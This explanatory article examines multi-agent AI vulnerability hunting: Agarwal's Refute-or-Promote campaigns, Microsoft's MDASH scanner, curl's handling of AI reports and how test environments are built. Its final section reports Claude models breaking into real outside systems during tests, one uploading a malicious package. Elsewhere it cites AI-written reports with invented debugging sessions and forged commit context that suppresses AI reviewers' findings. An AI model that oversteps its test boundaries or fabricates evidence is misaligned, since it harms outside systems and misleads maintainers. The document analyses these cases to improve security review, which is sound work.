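In most of the experiments on debates and defenders, the researchers knew the correct answers in advance, but Abhinav Agarwal did not. In early 2026, he used AI agents to search for unknown flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, a library that many programs rely on for encryption. His first OpenSSL campaign involved more than 80 agents. Ten of them reviewed one suspected flaw, and all ten confirmed it, including a more capable model that acted as arbiter. A single test showed that their reasoning was wrong.

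Agarwal sometimes writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but in his detailed account he mentions only ten dedicated reviewers, so ten is the safer figure for the false consensus. Most of the agents were Claude models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### The assumption that all ten shared

The suspected flaw concerned messages in CMS, a format for encrypted and signed data that secure email uses. The sender's software encrypts the message with a random key, pads that key with extra bytes in a fixed pattern, and encrypts the padded key with the recipient's public key. The recipient's software decrypts the padded key, checks the pattern, removes the padding and uses the key to decrypt the message.

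In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher published an attack on this type of padding. The attacker captures an encrypted key, sends the recipient's software many altered versions of it, and watches how the software responds. If the responses reveal which versions have valid padding after decryption, the attacker can gradually work out the original key. Cryptographers call software that reveals this a padding oracle.

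The ten reviewers wrongly assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real message key. In that case, decryption would succeed when the padding was valid and fail when it was not, so an attacker could tell the two apart. But only the original encrypted key yields the real message key. When an altered version happens to have valid padding, it produces a wrong key. The message then fails its integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid, so the attacker learns nothing from the response.

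A separate instance, which started without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which contradicted the reviewers' theory.

Agarwal partly blames a habit from another project. His agents had also been reviewing the C++ standard, where there is no program to run, so they could only reason about the text. They treated OpenSSL the same way, although they could have run it. A model that reviews configuration files without access to a running system has to work this way.

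### What the three test cases left open

In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) confirmed that the same part of the library did contain a padding oracle, though under special conditions. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic had reported it on 16 April. *CVE-2026-42768*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes two variants. In one, the attacker puts two encrypted keys in a message, first a good one and then the altered one. If the application hasn't specified which recipient it is, OpenSSL tries both keys even if the first works, and the error code can reveal whether the second had valid padding. In the other, the application has specified its recipient, but the message has no entry for that recipient. OpenSSL substitutes a random key, and the attacker compares the error code with the decrypted output.

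OpenSSL rated the flaw low in severity because it knows of no application that would let a remote attacker do either of these things. Neither OpenSSL nor NVD mentions Agarwal's campaign, and the discovery doesn't make the ten reviewers' argument sound, because that argument relied on a false assumption. But the discovery does limit what the test established, since three cases can show that a particular attack fails without showing that CMS decryption has no padding oracle. A team that closes a finding after a test fails to reproduce it should therefore record exactly what it tried.

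### How Refute-or-Promote works

Agarwal responded with a procedure called Refute-or-Promote, in which a candidate finding must pass several gates before it reaches a software maintainer. Agents first search different parts of the target and produce the candidates. Each candidate then goes to agents working in parallel, some told to try to disprove it and others to look for ways to make the attack work.

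The next reviewers start in a new session and see only the claim, not the earlier arguments or verdicts, so they can't follow the majority. The finding must also pass review by a critic from another model family, and in practice OpenAI's Codex checks the work of Claude agents. An empirical test is compulsory too, so somebody has to run the program and observe it, however many agents support the finding. Some industrial scanners also include this stage.

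Over 31 days and seven targets, the procedure rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates, a figure Agarwal reconstructed afterwards. In two later campaigns, on the encryption library wolfSSL and the colour-management library lcms2, he counted as he went, and the procedure rejected 25 of 30. These rates don't measure accuracy, since a procedure that rejected everything would score 100%. But four of the findings received CVE numbers and maintainers accepted a number of others, so the final list clearly contained real flaws.

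The critic from the other family made only about 3% of the rejections, or roughly four, but it saw only the candidates that earlier agents had let through, so the low share doesn't mean it was a poor reviewer. It did more in the campaign on libfuse, software that lets programs provide their own file systems, where Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude reviewers had approved and three bugs they had missed. Additional Claude agents didn't catch these, which fits Song's result with planted errors, though here too the second model may have been better at the task.

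The campaign can't show which gate mattered most, because Agarwal never ran it with one stage removed. He worked alone, chose his own targets, and kept changing the rules, which eventually numbered 56. Nobody else has repeated the work. He also didn't measure recall, so the number of real flaws among the rejected candidates is unknown.

His comparison of the two OpenSSL campaigns is also doubtful. The first produced no CVEs, and he credits the second, which required tests, with finding a flaw that lets an attacker exhaust a server's memory. He says the second campaign began on 29 March 2026, but according to OpenSSL he reported that flaw on 18 March. Either one of the dates is wrong or the flaw came from earlier work.

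### Reviewers who see only the claim

Agarwal's case for fresh reviewers draws on *Cross-Context Review* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed documents in sessions that included the whole conversation behind the document, the original request, or only the document. The original analysis found that seeing only the document was significantly better than reviewing in the same conversation, but it tested only the first of three runs. When Song later reanalysed the data without one run of uncertain origin, the F1 scores were 28.6% and 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting a new session may therefore do little on its own.

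There is stronger evidence for hiding other people's opinions. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and changed only the information around it. For example, they might tell a model that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, or that it had marked the code vulnerable. On a scale comparing the reassuring and alarming versions, the models' answers shifted by an average of 23.5% with the earlier verdict and 18.4% with the code author's reputation. The wording of the task had the largest effect, at 33.2%.

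These cues changed how readily a model flagged code, but not how well it told safe code from vulnerable code. Recall and false positives changed by nearly the same amount, and models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Hiding an earlier verdict should therefore make a reviewer more independent, but not more skilled. Asking the model to ignore such information is a poor substitute for hiding it. In a simulated attack, Shahriar and colleagues forged commit details and an earlier scan report, which suppressed up to 97% of previously detected vulnerabilities. Standard instructions in the prompt did not prevent this.

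A case from Agarwal's wolfSSL campaign shows why it is hard to tell from field reports how much a fresh reviewer helps. Three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about the byte order of a private key. A reviewer that had no earlier context and was told to refute them caught the mistake. But this reviewer was also a more capable model, so its lack of context may not have been the reason.

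To check a claim about a configuration, a reviewer needs the relevant settings as well as the claim. If it reads only that the admin port is open to the internet, it will probably agree that this is dangerous. It also needs the load balancer's mode and the list of trusted certificates. The team should leave every relevant setting visible but hide the verdicts, the severity ratings and the names of those who approved a setting. It should also remove comments such as "checked by the security team" from the reviewer's copy.

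### The real flaw that every reviewer rejected

The lcms2 campaign produced the opposite mistake. PDF viewers and other programs use the lcms2 library to convert colours, and one candidate flaw was an error in how it calculates the size of a table. NVD's *CVE-2026-41254 Detail* attributes the flaw to a check for an oversized number that comes too late, after the multiplication. In the fourth round of review, the agents unanimously decided not to report it because they believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and would have no plausible way to deliver it to a victim.

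Agarwal overrode them. He had another agent search for table dimensions that would trigger the error with a smaller file, and it found one of 4.8 KB. The reviewers had assumed that the smallest file they knew of was the smallest possible.

The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. In a later update, Agarwal (2026) reported that its official severity had risen from 4.0 to 7.5 out of 10. According to the timeline in *A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler*, the library's maintainer had already corrected the code in February and March 2026, before Agarwal filed his report on 13 April. The correction reached users only with version 2.19 on 24 April. The case is weak evidence that the agents could discover something new, but it clearly shows that the unanimous rejection was wrong.

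It also gives a small hint about the missing recall figure. The procedure had rejected one of the four findings that received CVE numbers, and that finding was restored only because a person intervened.

Telling agents to refute a flaw can produce false agreement just as telling them to find flaws can. Agents that share training and instructions are likely to settle on the same objection, and a confident claim that an attack is impractical may discourage the next agent from looking for an easier version of it. Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence, whether the agents confirm a flaw or reject it, although he bases this on a handful of cases.

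More controlled evidence supports this. Liu and Gao's checker confirmed only 31% of the true warnings it saw and refuted 45%. In an earlier pilot with 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the same model judged 10 pairs correctly with ordinary instructions. It judged only five or six correctly when it had to complete a checklist of things the code must guarantee, because completing the list made it more likely to call a function safe. When asked to reconsider its verdicts in light of the listed concerns, it changed seven, and five of those changes wrongly marked a repaired function as vulnerable. The pilot was small, but the model's verdicts seem to have shifted toward whichever answer the task encouraged.

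Demanding a concrete attack for each claim doesn't solve this by itself, as Galea Curmi and Wilde found when their models rejected many true reports. These losses can accumulate across a series of gates. If each of three gates independently rejects 20% of the true findings that reach it, together they reject 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the gates share all their errors, the total loss is only 20%, but another refuting agent won't recover the lost findings.

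Agarwal proposes, but hasn't tested, adding an agent to try to confirm each unanimously rejected finding without seeing why the others rejected it. For the example service's deployment role, the refuting agents might all conclude that deployment needs those permissions. The team could give the extra agent the more specific task of searching the account for a powerful role that trusts the service that runs functions. If it finds one, the team has a concrete attack to try.

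### Testing a configuration finding

For a configuration, the equivalent of compiling OpenSSL is sending the request or assuming the role in a copy of the deployment. All five of the example service's settings can be tested directly, but any of these tests can give a misleading result.

| Setting | Test in a copy | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | From inside the container, try to read a harmless marker file on the node | The copy has a sandbox that the original lacks |
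| Service account with full rights | Use the account's token to start a harmless new container | The copy has stricter rules for new containers |
| Bucket readable by any AWS customer | List and open a dummy file from an unrelated AWS account | The tester sends an anonymous request or uses the team's own account |
| Admin port | Try to connect with no certificate, an untrusted one and a trusted one | All three attempts fail because the service is down |
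| Deployment role | Assume the role, attach a powerful role to a new function and have the function report its identity | The copy doesn't contain the powerful role |

The bucket shows how easily a test can miss a real weakness or report a false one. An anonymous request fails because the access list admits only signed-in customers, so a careless tester would dismiss the weakness. A request from the team's own account succeeds, but it might succeed even if the bucket were private.

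Agarwal ran into the second problem while working on wolfSSL. A program meant to prove that the library leaked secret information had instead detected the result of its own calculation. He then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour. For configurations, a simple safeguard is to run the same test on a second copy with only the disputed setting changed. If the outsider can still read the file after the team removes the grant, something else is allowing the access.

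The admin port needs the opposite safeguard, which is to check that a connection with a trusted certificate succeeds. Otherwise, a refused connection proves nothing about the certificate check. The tester should also look for a way around the load balancer. If the program behind it has its own public address, an attacker can bypass the certificate check, much as the two-key message avoided the conditions of an ordinary OpenSSL test.

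Teams that run Kubernetes can use some existing tools. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) cites Kubernetes Goat, a practice environment for learning about cluster security, and Datadog's KubeHound, which maps possible attack routes through a cluster. The team would still have to try a mapped route to confirm that it works.

### Findings that resist a test

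A test can show that strangers are able to read the bucket, but not whether the company meant to publish its contents. Agarwal's agents had a similar problem with the C++ standard, when several models from the same family confirmed a defect that turned out to be a deliberate decision, recorded only in the change log of a paper. For a configuration, the owner of the system may have to say what was intended.

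Other weaknesses matter only after something else has gone wrong. If a team deletes its logs after a week, no single request will reveal the weakness, but investigators may be unable to trace an intruder who got in a month earlier. The team can rehearse this kind of incident, though the result will depend on the scenario it chooses. Rare conditions, such as a permission that exists only while a backup system takes over, are also hard to reproduce.

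A copy may also lack the part that makes a setting dangerous, such as a partner company's systems or the original's configuration drift. Testing the original avoids this problem but could interrupt the service or expose real data, so the team may have to send only harmless requests.

*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a sensible way to handle similar findings in the software that runs AI systems. Its tool runs an attack in a sandbox when feasible. Otherwise, it lists the conditions it couldn't settle and keeps its conclusion cautious. For the deployment role, such an entry might read: "Exploitable if a powerful role trusts the service that runs functions; role definitions not supplied." The finding stays open until someone provides the definitions.

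## Accuracy in use: Microsoft's scanner and reports to software maintainers

Agarwal ran his procedure alone, on seven targets. Microsoft has built a similar sequence into MDASH, a scanner that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. It is the largest documented system of this kind with a debate stage, and it searches source code rather than configurations. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* introduced it on 12 May 2026 and describes five stages:

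1. MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to it in order to map the attack surface.
2. Auditor agents search the code and report possible flaws with their evidence.
3. Other agents, called debaters, argue for and against each finding. They dispute whether an attacker could reach the flaw and exploit it.
4. MDASH merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. Where the type of flaw allows it, further agents build an input that should trigger the flaw, and run it.

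Users can change which models fill these roles. Microsoft says a leading model does the hardest reasoning, smaller models handle debates in bulk, and another leading model gives an independent opinion. The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* points out that Microsoft did not name the models, which makes it hard to judge how independent they were.

### When a failed refutation counts as evidence

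According to Microsoft, a finding becomes more credible when an auditor reports it and the debater can't refute it. This is sound reasoning if the debater refutes false findings more often than true ones. The odds that a surviving finding is real are

odds before the debate × (share of true findings that survive / share of false findings that survive).

Suppose 30% of the auditors' findings are real. The table shows how much four hypothetical debaters would change that.

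| Debater | True findings refuted | False findings refuted | Survivors that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can usually tell them apart | 10% | 60% | 49% |
| Shares the auditor's misconceptions | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Objects to both equally often | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Refutes true findings more often | 40% | 20% | 24% |

Surviving the debate is good evidence that a finding is real only with the first of these debaters. The second resembles the reviewers in Agarwal's OpenSSL case, where a debater with the same false assumption as the other ten would have let the finding through. The third adds no information and discards 60% of the real flaws.

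A debater can make the remaining findings more credible but still do harm by rejecting real ones. Liu and Gao's checker rejected 79% of false alarms but also 45% of true warnings. At those rates, 53% of the remaining findings in this example would be real, a higher share than any in the table, but the review would have lost nearly half of its real findings.

Adding debaters raises the odds further only if they make different mistakes. If three debaters like the first one in the table worked independently and all failed to refute a finding, the chance that it was real would rise from 30% to about 83%. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 49%, the same as with one debater. MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner* reports Microsoft's view that confidence rises when several models reach the same conclusion. This also depends on the models making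 different mistakes.

Microsoft has not published how often its debaters refute true findings or how often they refute false ones, so outsiders can't tell which of the four hypothetical debaters Microsoft's resemble.

### What MDASH found

Microsoft published five main results with the launch.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Flaws planted in a sample driver, one run | 21 of 21, with no false positives |
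| Past cases in clfs.sys, which manages Windows log files | 96% of 28 |
| Past cases in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic | 7 of 7 |
| New flaws in Windows | 16 CVEs, four of them critical |
| CyberGym, a public benchmark | 88.45% of 1,507 tasks |

The sample driver is a good test because Microsoft uses it to interview security researchers and has never published it, so the models could not have seen the answers. But it contains only 21 flaws, and a scanner that finds 87% of such flaws would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. A scanner that finds only 65% would also have about a 5% chance of finding all seven cases in tcpip.sys.

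The past cases may also have been easier for MDASH than new ones. Microsoft says it designed the specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, but it doesn't say whether it left out the 35 cases used in the test. It also wrote an extension specifically for clfs.sys. The extension builds the log files needed to trigger a suspected flaw, and Microsoft credits it with part of the 96%. Microsoft warns that the result doesn't predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find. It doesn't report how many false positives there were in either test on past cases.

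The 16 CVEs are the best evidence that MDASH finds unknown flaws in heavily reviewed code. But they don't show how many flaws it missed, and measuring its precision would also require the number of candidates that the engineers rejected.

In one of the 16, a Windows service for encrypted connections copied a record that contained a pointer to a block of memory, so both copies pointed to the same block. The service then released the block once for each copy, which could let an attacker run code on the machine. The error involved six source files. The best clue was in one of them, where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly.

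Microsoft presents this flaw as one that single-model systems missed, but it describes no test in which a single model tried to find it. It says a model can't see the error when it reads one function or file. That supports giving the model more files and several steps, which a team could do with one model. A configuration reviewer could use a similar comparison. If nine of a company's ten storage buckets block public access and the tenth doesn't, the difference is worth investigating.

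In the version of CyberGym that Microsoft used, each task supplies the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and the system has to produce an input that triggers it. This is a narrower task than searching code for flaws. Every task contains a real flaw, so the score doesn't measure how often MDASH would raise a false alarm about safe code. Among the failures in which MDASH targeted the wrong part of the code, 82% came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

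At launch, the next best entry on the leaderboard scored 83.1%. The Decoder objects that this comparison is between a whole system and individual models, which would probably also do better inside a similar system.

### Later scores and a smaller model

In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that MDASH's CyberGym score had risen to 96.55% in less than three weeks, but did not explain what had changed. So few tasks remain unsolved that the benchmark can no longer measure much further progress.

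In July, Microsoft added its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which uses only 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters at a time. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with this one raised the score from 88.4%, the May result, to 95.95%. But the new version solved about nine fewer tasks than the June version, so the model card is poor evidence that the replacement improved accuracy.

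The result is better evidence that a cheap model can do most of the work. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), the new model handles about 95% of it, and MDASH sends the more demanding tasks to GPT-5.4. Without MDASH, the same small model scored zero on all three parts of a test of writing working attacks, so the surrounding system and GPT-5.4 may account for much of the result.

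This arrangement also weakens the case that variety among the models explains the accuracy. The model card lists both discovery and validation among the small model's tasks, so the same model may often report a flaw and then argue about it. If so, MDASH kept almost all of its June score with less variety. But this is only an indirect test, because the system is told in CyberGym that a flaw exists, so the debaters have little to settle.

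None of the published figures separates the effects of the debate stage, the mix of models and the proof stage. The sample driver would suit such a test, since Microsoft knows where all 21 flaws are. It could run MDASH without debaters, then with one model in every role, then without the proofs, and count the flaws it finds and the false positives each time. Until someone does this, a team can't infer from MDASH's results that a debate would improve its own review.

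The proof stage is probably a large part of the reason for the low number of false positives, because a flaw that crashes a running program is hard to dispute. A team reviewing a configuration could also imitate Microsoft's log-file extension by giving the model the cloud provider's rules on how permissions combine. In June, Microsoft announced a further tool that supplements code findings with facts from the running system, such as whether the program is exposed to the internet. Microsoft published no accuracy figures for this tool, although such facts often determine whether a setting is dangerous.

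### What maintainers make of AI reports

Microsoft's engineers work with the people who build its scanner, but most open-source maintainers receive reports from strangers and have to decide whether each one is right. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, has published unusually detailed accounts of dealing with such reports.

curl paid people who reported vulnerabilities from April 2019 until 1 February 2026, when it ended the payments because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, said that these reports took a long time to debunk and caused a serious mental toll. He also thought that many reporters were acting in bad faith and exaggerating whatever they found. In an October talk, Stenberg (2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*) described a typical bad report. The function said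 to be at fault did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter had invented the debugging session.

The reports then improved quickly. In an April 2026 post listed in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes his view that better tools were the main cause, since many other projects saw the same change. Ending the payments might also have driven away the worst reporters. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the worthless reports were practically gone, although AI had played some part in every report of the previous few months. His *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026 describes an exception, in which a researcher's AI had grossly misled him.

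The remaining problem is that models misreport real defects as vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the clearest count. OSS-Scanner is an Anthropic service that scans important open-source programs, using models that Anthropic does not appear to name. curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November and judged every one.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
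|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, but 91% if any real defect counts. Fixing all 41 defects improves the program, but a security team deciding what to fix immediately needs to know which five are vulnerabilities.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of them, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. The difference is partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner had also rated 44 of its 45 findings as low in severity, and none as disastrous.

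The findings came with reproducers, which are programs or inputs that demonstrate the reported behaviour. A reproducer can show that a program crashes or returns the wrong answer, but it can't always show that an attacker gains anything from it. MDASH's proof stage has the same limitation for any flaw whose danger depends on how people use the program. Similarly, a test that only reached the example service's admin port would not show whether that access is dangerous.

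An earlier scan shows that a second check by a model may not solve this problem. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, used it to examine curl. Several agents read files in parallel, and the main session checked every candidate against the source code before recording it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers judged that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives that described limitations already explained in curl's documentation. The main session evidently had the code but didn't give enough weight to curl's documented behavior.

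### More scanners and more reports

The curl accounts are also a rough field test of using several reviewers, because different tools scanned the program one after another. Before the Mythos scan, tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 fixes over 8 to 10 months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos added one vulnerability and about 20 bugs. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, reported 22 issues. One was a confirmed vulnerability as of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. OSS-Scanner then found another five in November.

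Each reviewer found something that the earlier ones had missed or that had entered the code since. This supports repeated searching, but it doesn't show that different models were necessary. The tools also improved during the year, and nobody ran the first tool again for comparison. A team also can't rank the tools by these totals, because the first ones had the easiest bugs to find. Stenberg acknowledges this but still saw no sign that Mythos was much better than its predecessors.

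Matching reports from different people are weaker confirmation than they seem. In the discussion that Elektroniktidningen covered, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, said, like Stenberg, that reports of the same flaw can arrive several days in a row. If the reporters used similar tools, their agreement mostly shows that those tools tend to find the flaw. Their agreement is also a reason to fix the flaw quickly, because an attacker with the same tools could find it too.

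Better reports can take longer to check than bad ones. Stenberg estimated in his talk that assessing a report takes hours to days. If each of the 45 findings had taken three hours, curl's maintainers would have spent 135 hours on them, or 27 hours for each vulnerability. Long reports add to the work, and Stenberg complains that models write hundreds of lines even for simple problems. A team that asks several models to review a configuration could require each report to start with a short paragraph that names the setting, the attacker's starting point and what the attacker gains.

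The maintainers have tried several ways to control the load. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the result as "fine". Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 explains that, after a run of about ten new reports a day in October, they decided to handle those of low and medium severity in public so that other people could help. A company probably shouldn't publish weaknesses in its own configuration, but it can limit how many findings reach its engineers at once and send the most serious first.

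### Why fixes are a poor measure of accuracy

Anthropic's wider effort has produced far more reports than fixes. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to help secure critical software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked fixed in this ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

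The other 96% were not necessarily false, since a report may still be waiting for someone to read it or for the next release. Of the 41 real defects that OSS-Scanner found in curl, eleven still had no fix about two weeks later, even though curl has an experienced team that works through reports quickly. A smaller project may have only one volunteer and take longer.

A fix doesn't prove that a report was right about a vulnerability either, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs. If curl's maintainers repaired all 41 defects, a count of fixes would make the scanner look 91% accurate, even though they accepted only five of its security claims. Measuring precision requires judging a random sample of the reports, including unfixed ones.

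The same applies inside a company. Engineers may leave a real weakness in place because the repair would interrupt a service, or change a harmless setting because that is quicker than arguing about it. A team that wants to know which models to trust should record whether it judged each finding to be correct, and record separately what it did in response.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

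In one of the 45 findings in curl, the scanner reported correct behaviour as a vulnerability and proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it reported. The maintainers noticed, but a team that applied patches automatically might not have. In the example service, the same kind of error would be a recommendation to move the load balancer from verify mode to passthrough mode.

A model can correctly detect a flaw and still misidentify its cause. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ten models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4 and are all now dated. Each model received the code from before and after the repair of 114 known vulnerabilities. It had to state whether the code was vulnerable and name the root cause, first without help and then with the type of flaw supplied.

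The correct causes came from the patches and developers' discussions, and human experts checked them. GPT-5 then compared each model's explanation with the correct one. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had the wrong reason. The share was 34.6% without help and 26.1% when the models knew the type of flaw. In a sample that people also graded, 9% of GPT-5's "wrong reason" labels and 1.5% of its "right reason" labels were mistaken. Correcting for this would lower the 30.3% by only about two points.

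Many of these correct verdicts were probably lucky. The models were right on 52.5% of their 4,560 verdicts, while flipping a coin would have been right on half. A model that guesses "vulnerable" will often be correct without knowing why. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case. Without help, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but identified the real cause in less than 10%. More accurate models should make fewer lucky guesses, so the 30% may be too high for current models.

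In another respect, the figure may be too low. Only 2,280 of the verdicts concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct ones must include some that rightly cleared repaired code. The study's scoring rules don't cover the reasons for those verdicts. The models could therefore have given the wrong reason for well over 30% of the vulnerable functions they correctly flagged.

In one example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause, one that assembled some text. The flaw was in an earlier line that copied an address, and the model's report described that line as "good practice". The verdict would have counted as correct in a vote on whether the function was vulnerable, but a developer who followed the report would probably have rewritten the harmless line and left the vulnerability in place.

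Several models can likewise seem to agree about a configuration when they don't. Suppose three of them flag the example service's storage bucket. The first reports that the files aren't encrypted, the second that all company staff can read them, and the third that any AWS customer can. A program that merges findings about the same setting would record that all three agree. But only the third model has identified the access that the team needs to remove. Turning on encryption or asking staff to be careful wouldn't necessarily keep outsiders out.

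Reviewers should therefore compare the reasons before they count the votes, and whoever repairs the setting should repeat the attack afterwards.

The explanations were also sensitive to superficial changes. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without altering what they did, for instance by renaming variables and adding code that never ran. Without help, the models' average F1 score for reasoning fell by half, from 53.5% to 26.8%. The paper gives the drop as 26.7%, which should be 26.7 percentage points. The many names in a configuration could have a similar effect. A team could check by renaming the deployment role in a test copy, for example from "deploy" to "role-7", and seeing whether the models still reach the same conclusion for the same reason.

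To address this, the researchers trained a small model to set out its reasoning as a graph, in which each step names the earlier steps it depends on and the chain begins with facts from the code. Its F1 score for reasoning was on average 13.3% higher than with other training methods. When given the type of flaw, it scored 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can't easily train such a model for its own configuration, but it can ask a model to use the same format. If the model can't quote the setting behind a step in its argument against the deployment role, the engineer knows which file to look for.

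### Tests that reach real systems

Running a test can settle many of these disputes, but an AI agent carrying it out may attack the wrong target. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

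Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The instructions had wrongly described the models' surroundings, so network restrictions and permissions have to keep an agent inside the test, because telling it to stay there is not enough.

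The test environment therefore needs its own security review before the agents start. For the example service, the copy should be in a separate AWS account with its own keys and dummy data. The separation matters most for the deployment role, because an agent testing that weakness in the original's account could obtain real administrator rights and change the live service.

Blocking all network traffic would be safest, but it would prevent some tests, because the agent has to send requests to AWS to find out whether an outsider can read the bucket. The team can allow only the addresses the test needs and keep every credential for the original system out of the copy. An engineer should then check from inside the copy that requests to an unrelated website and to the original's storage fail, and that a request to an allowed address succeeds.
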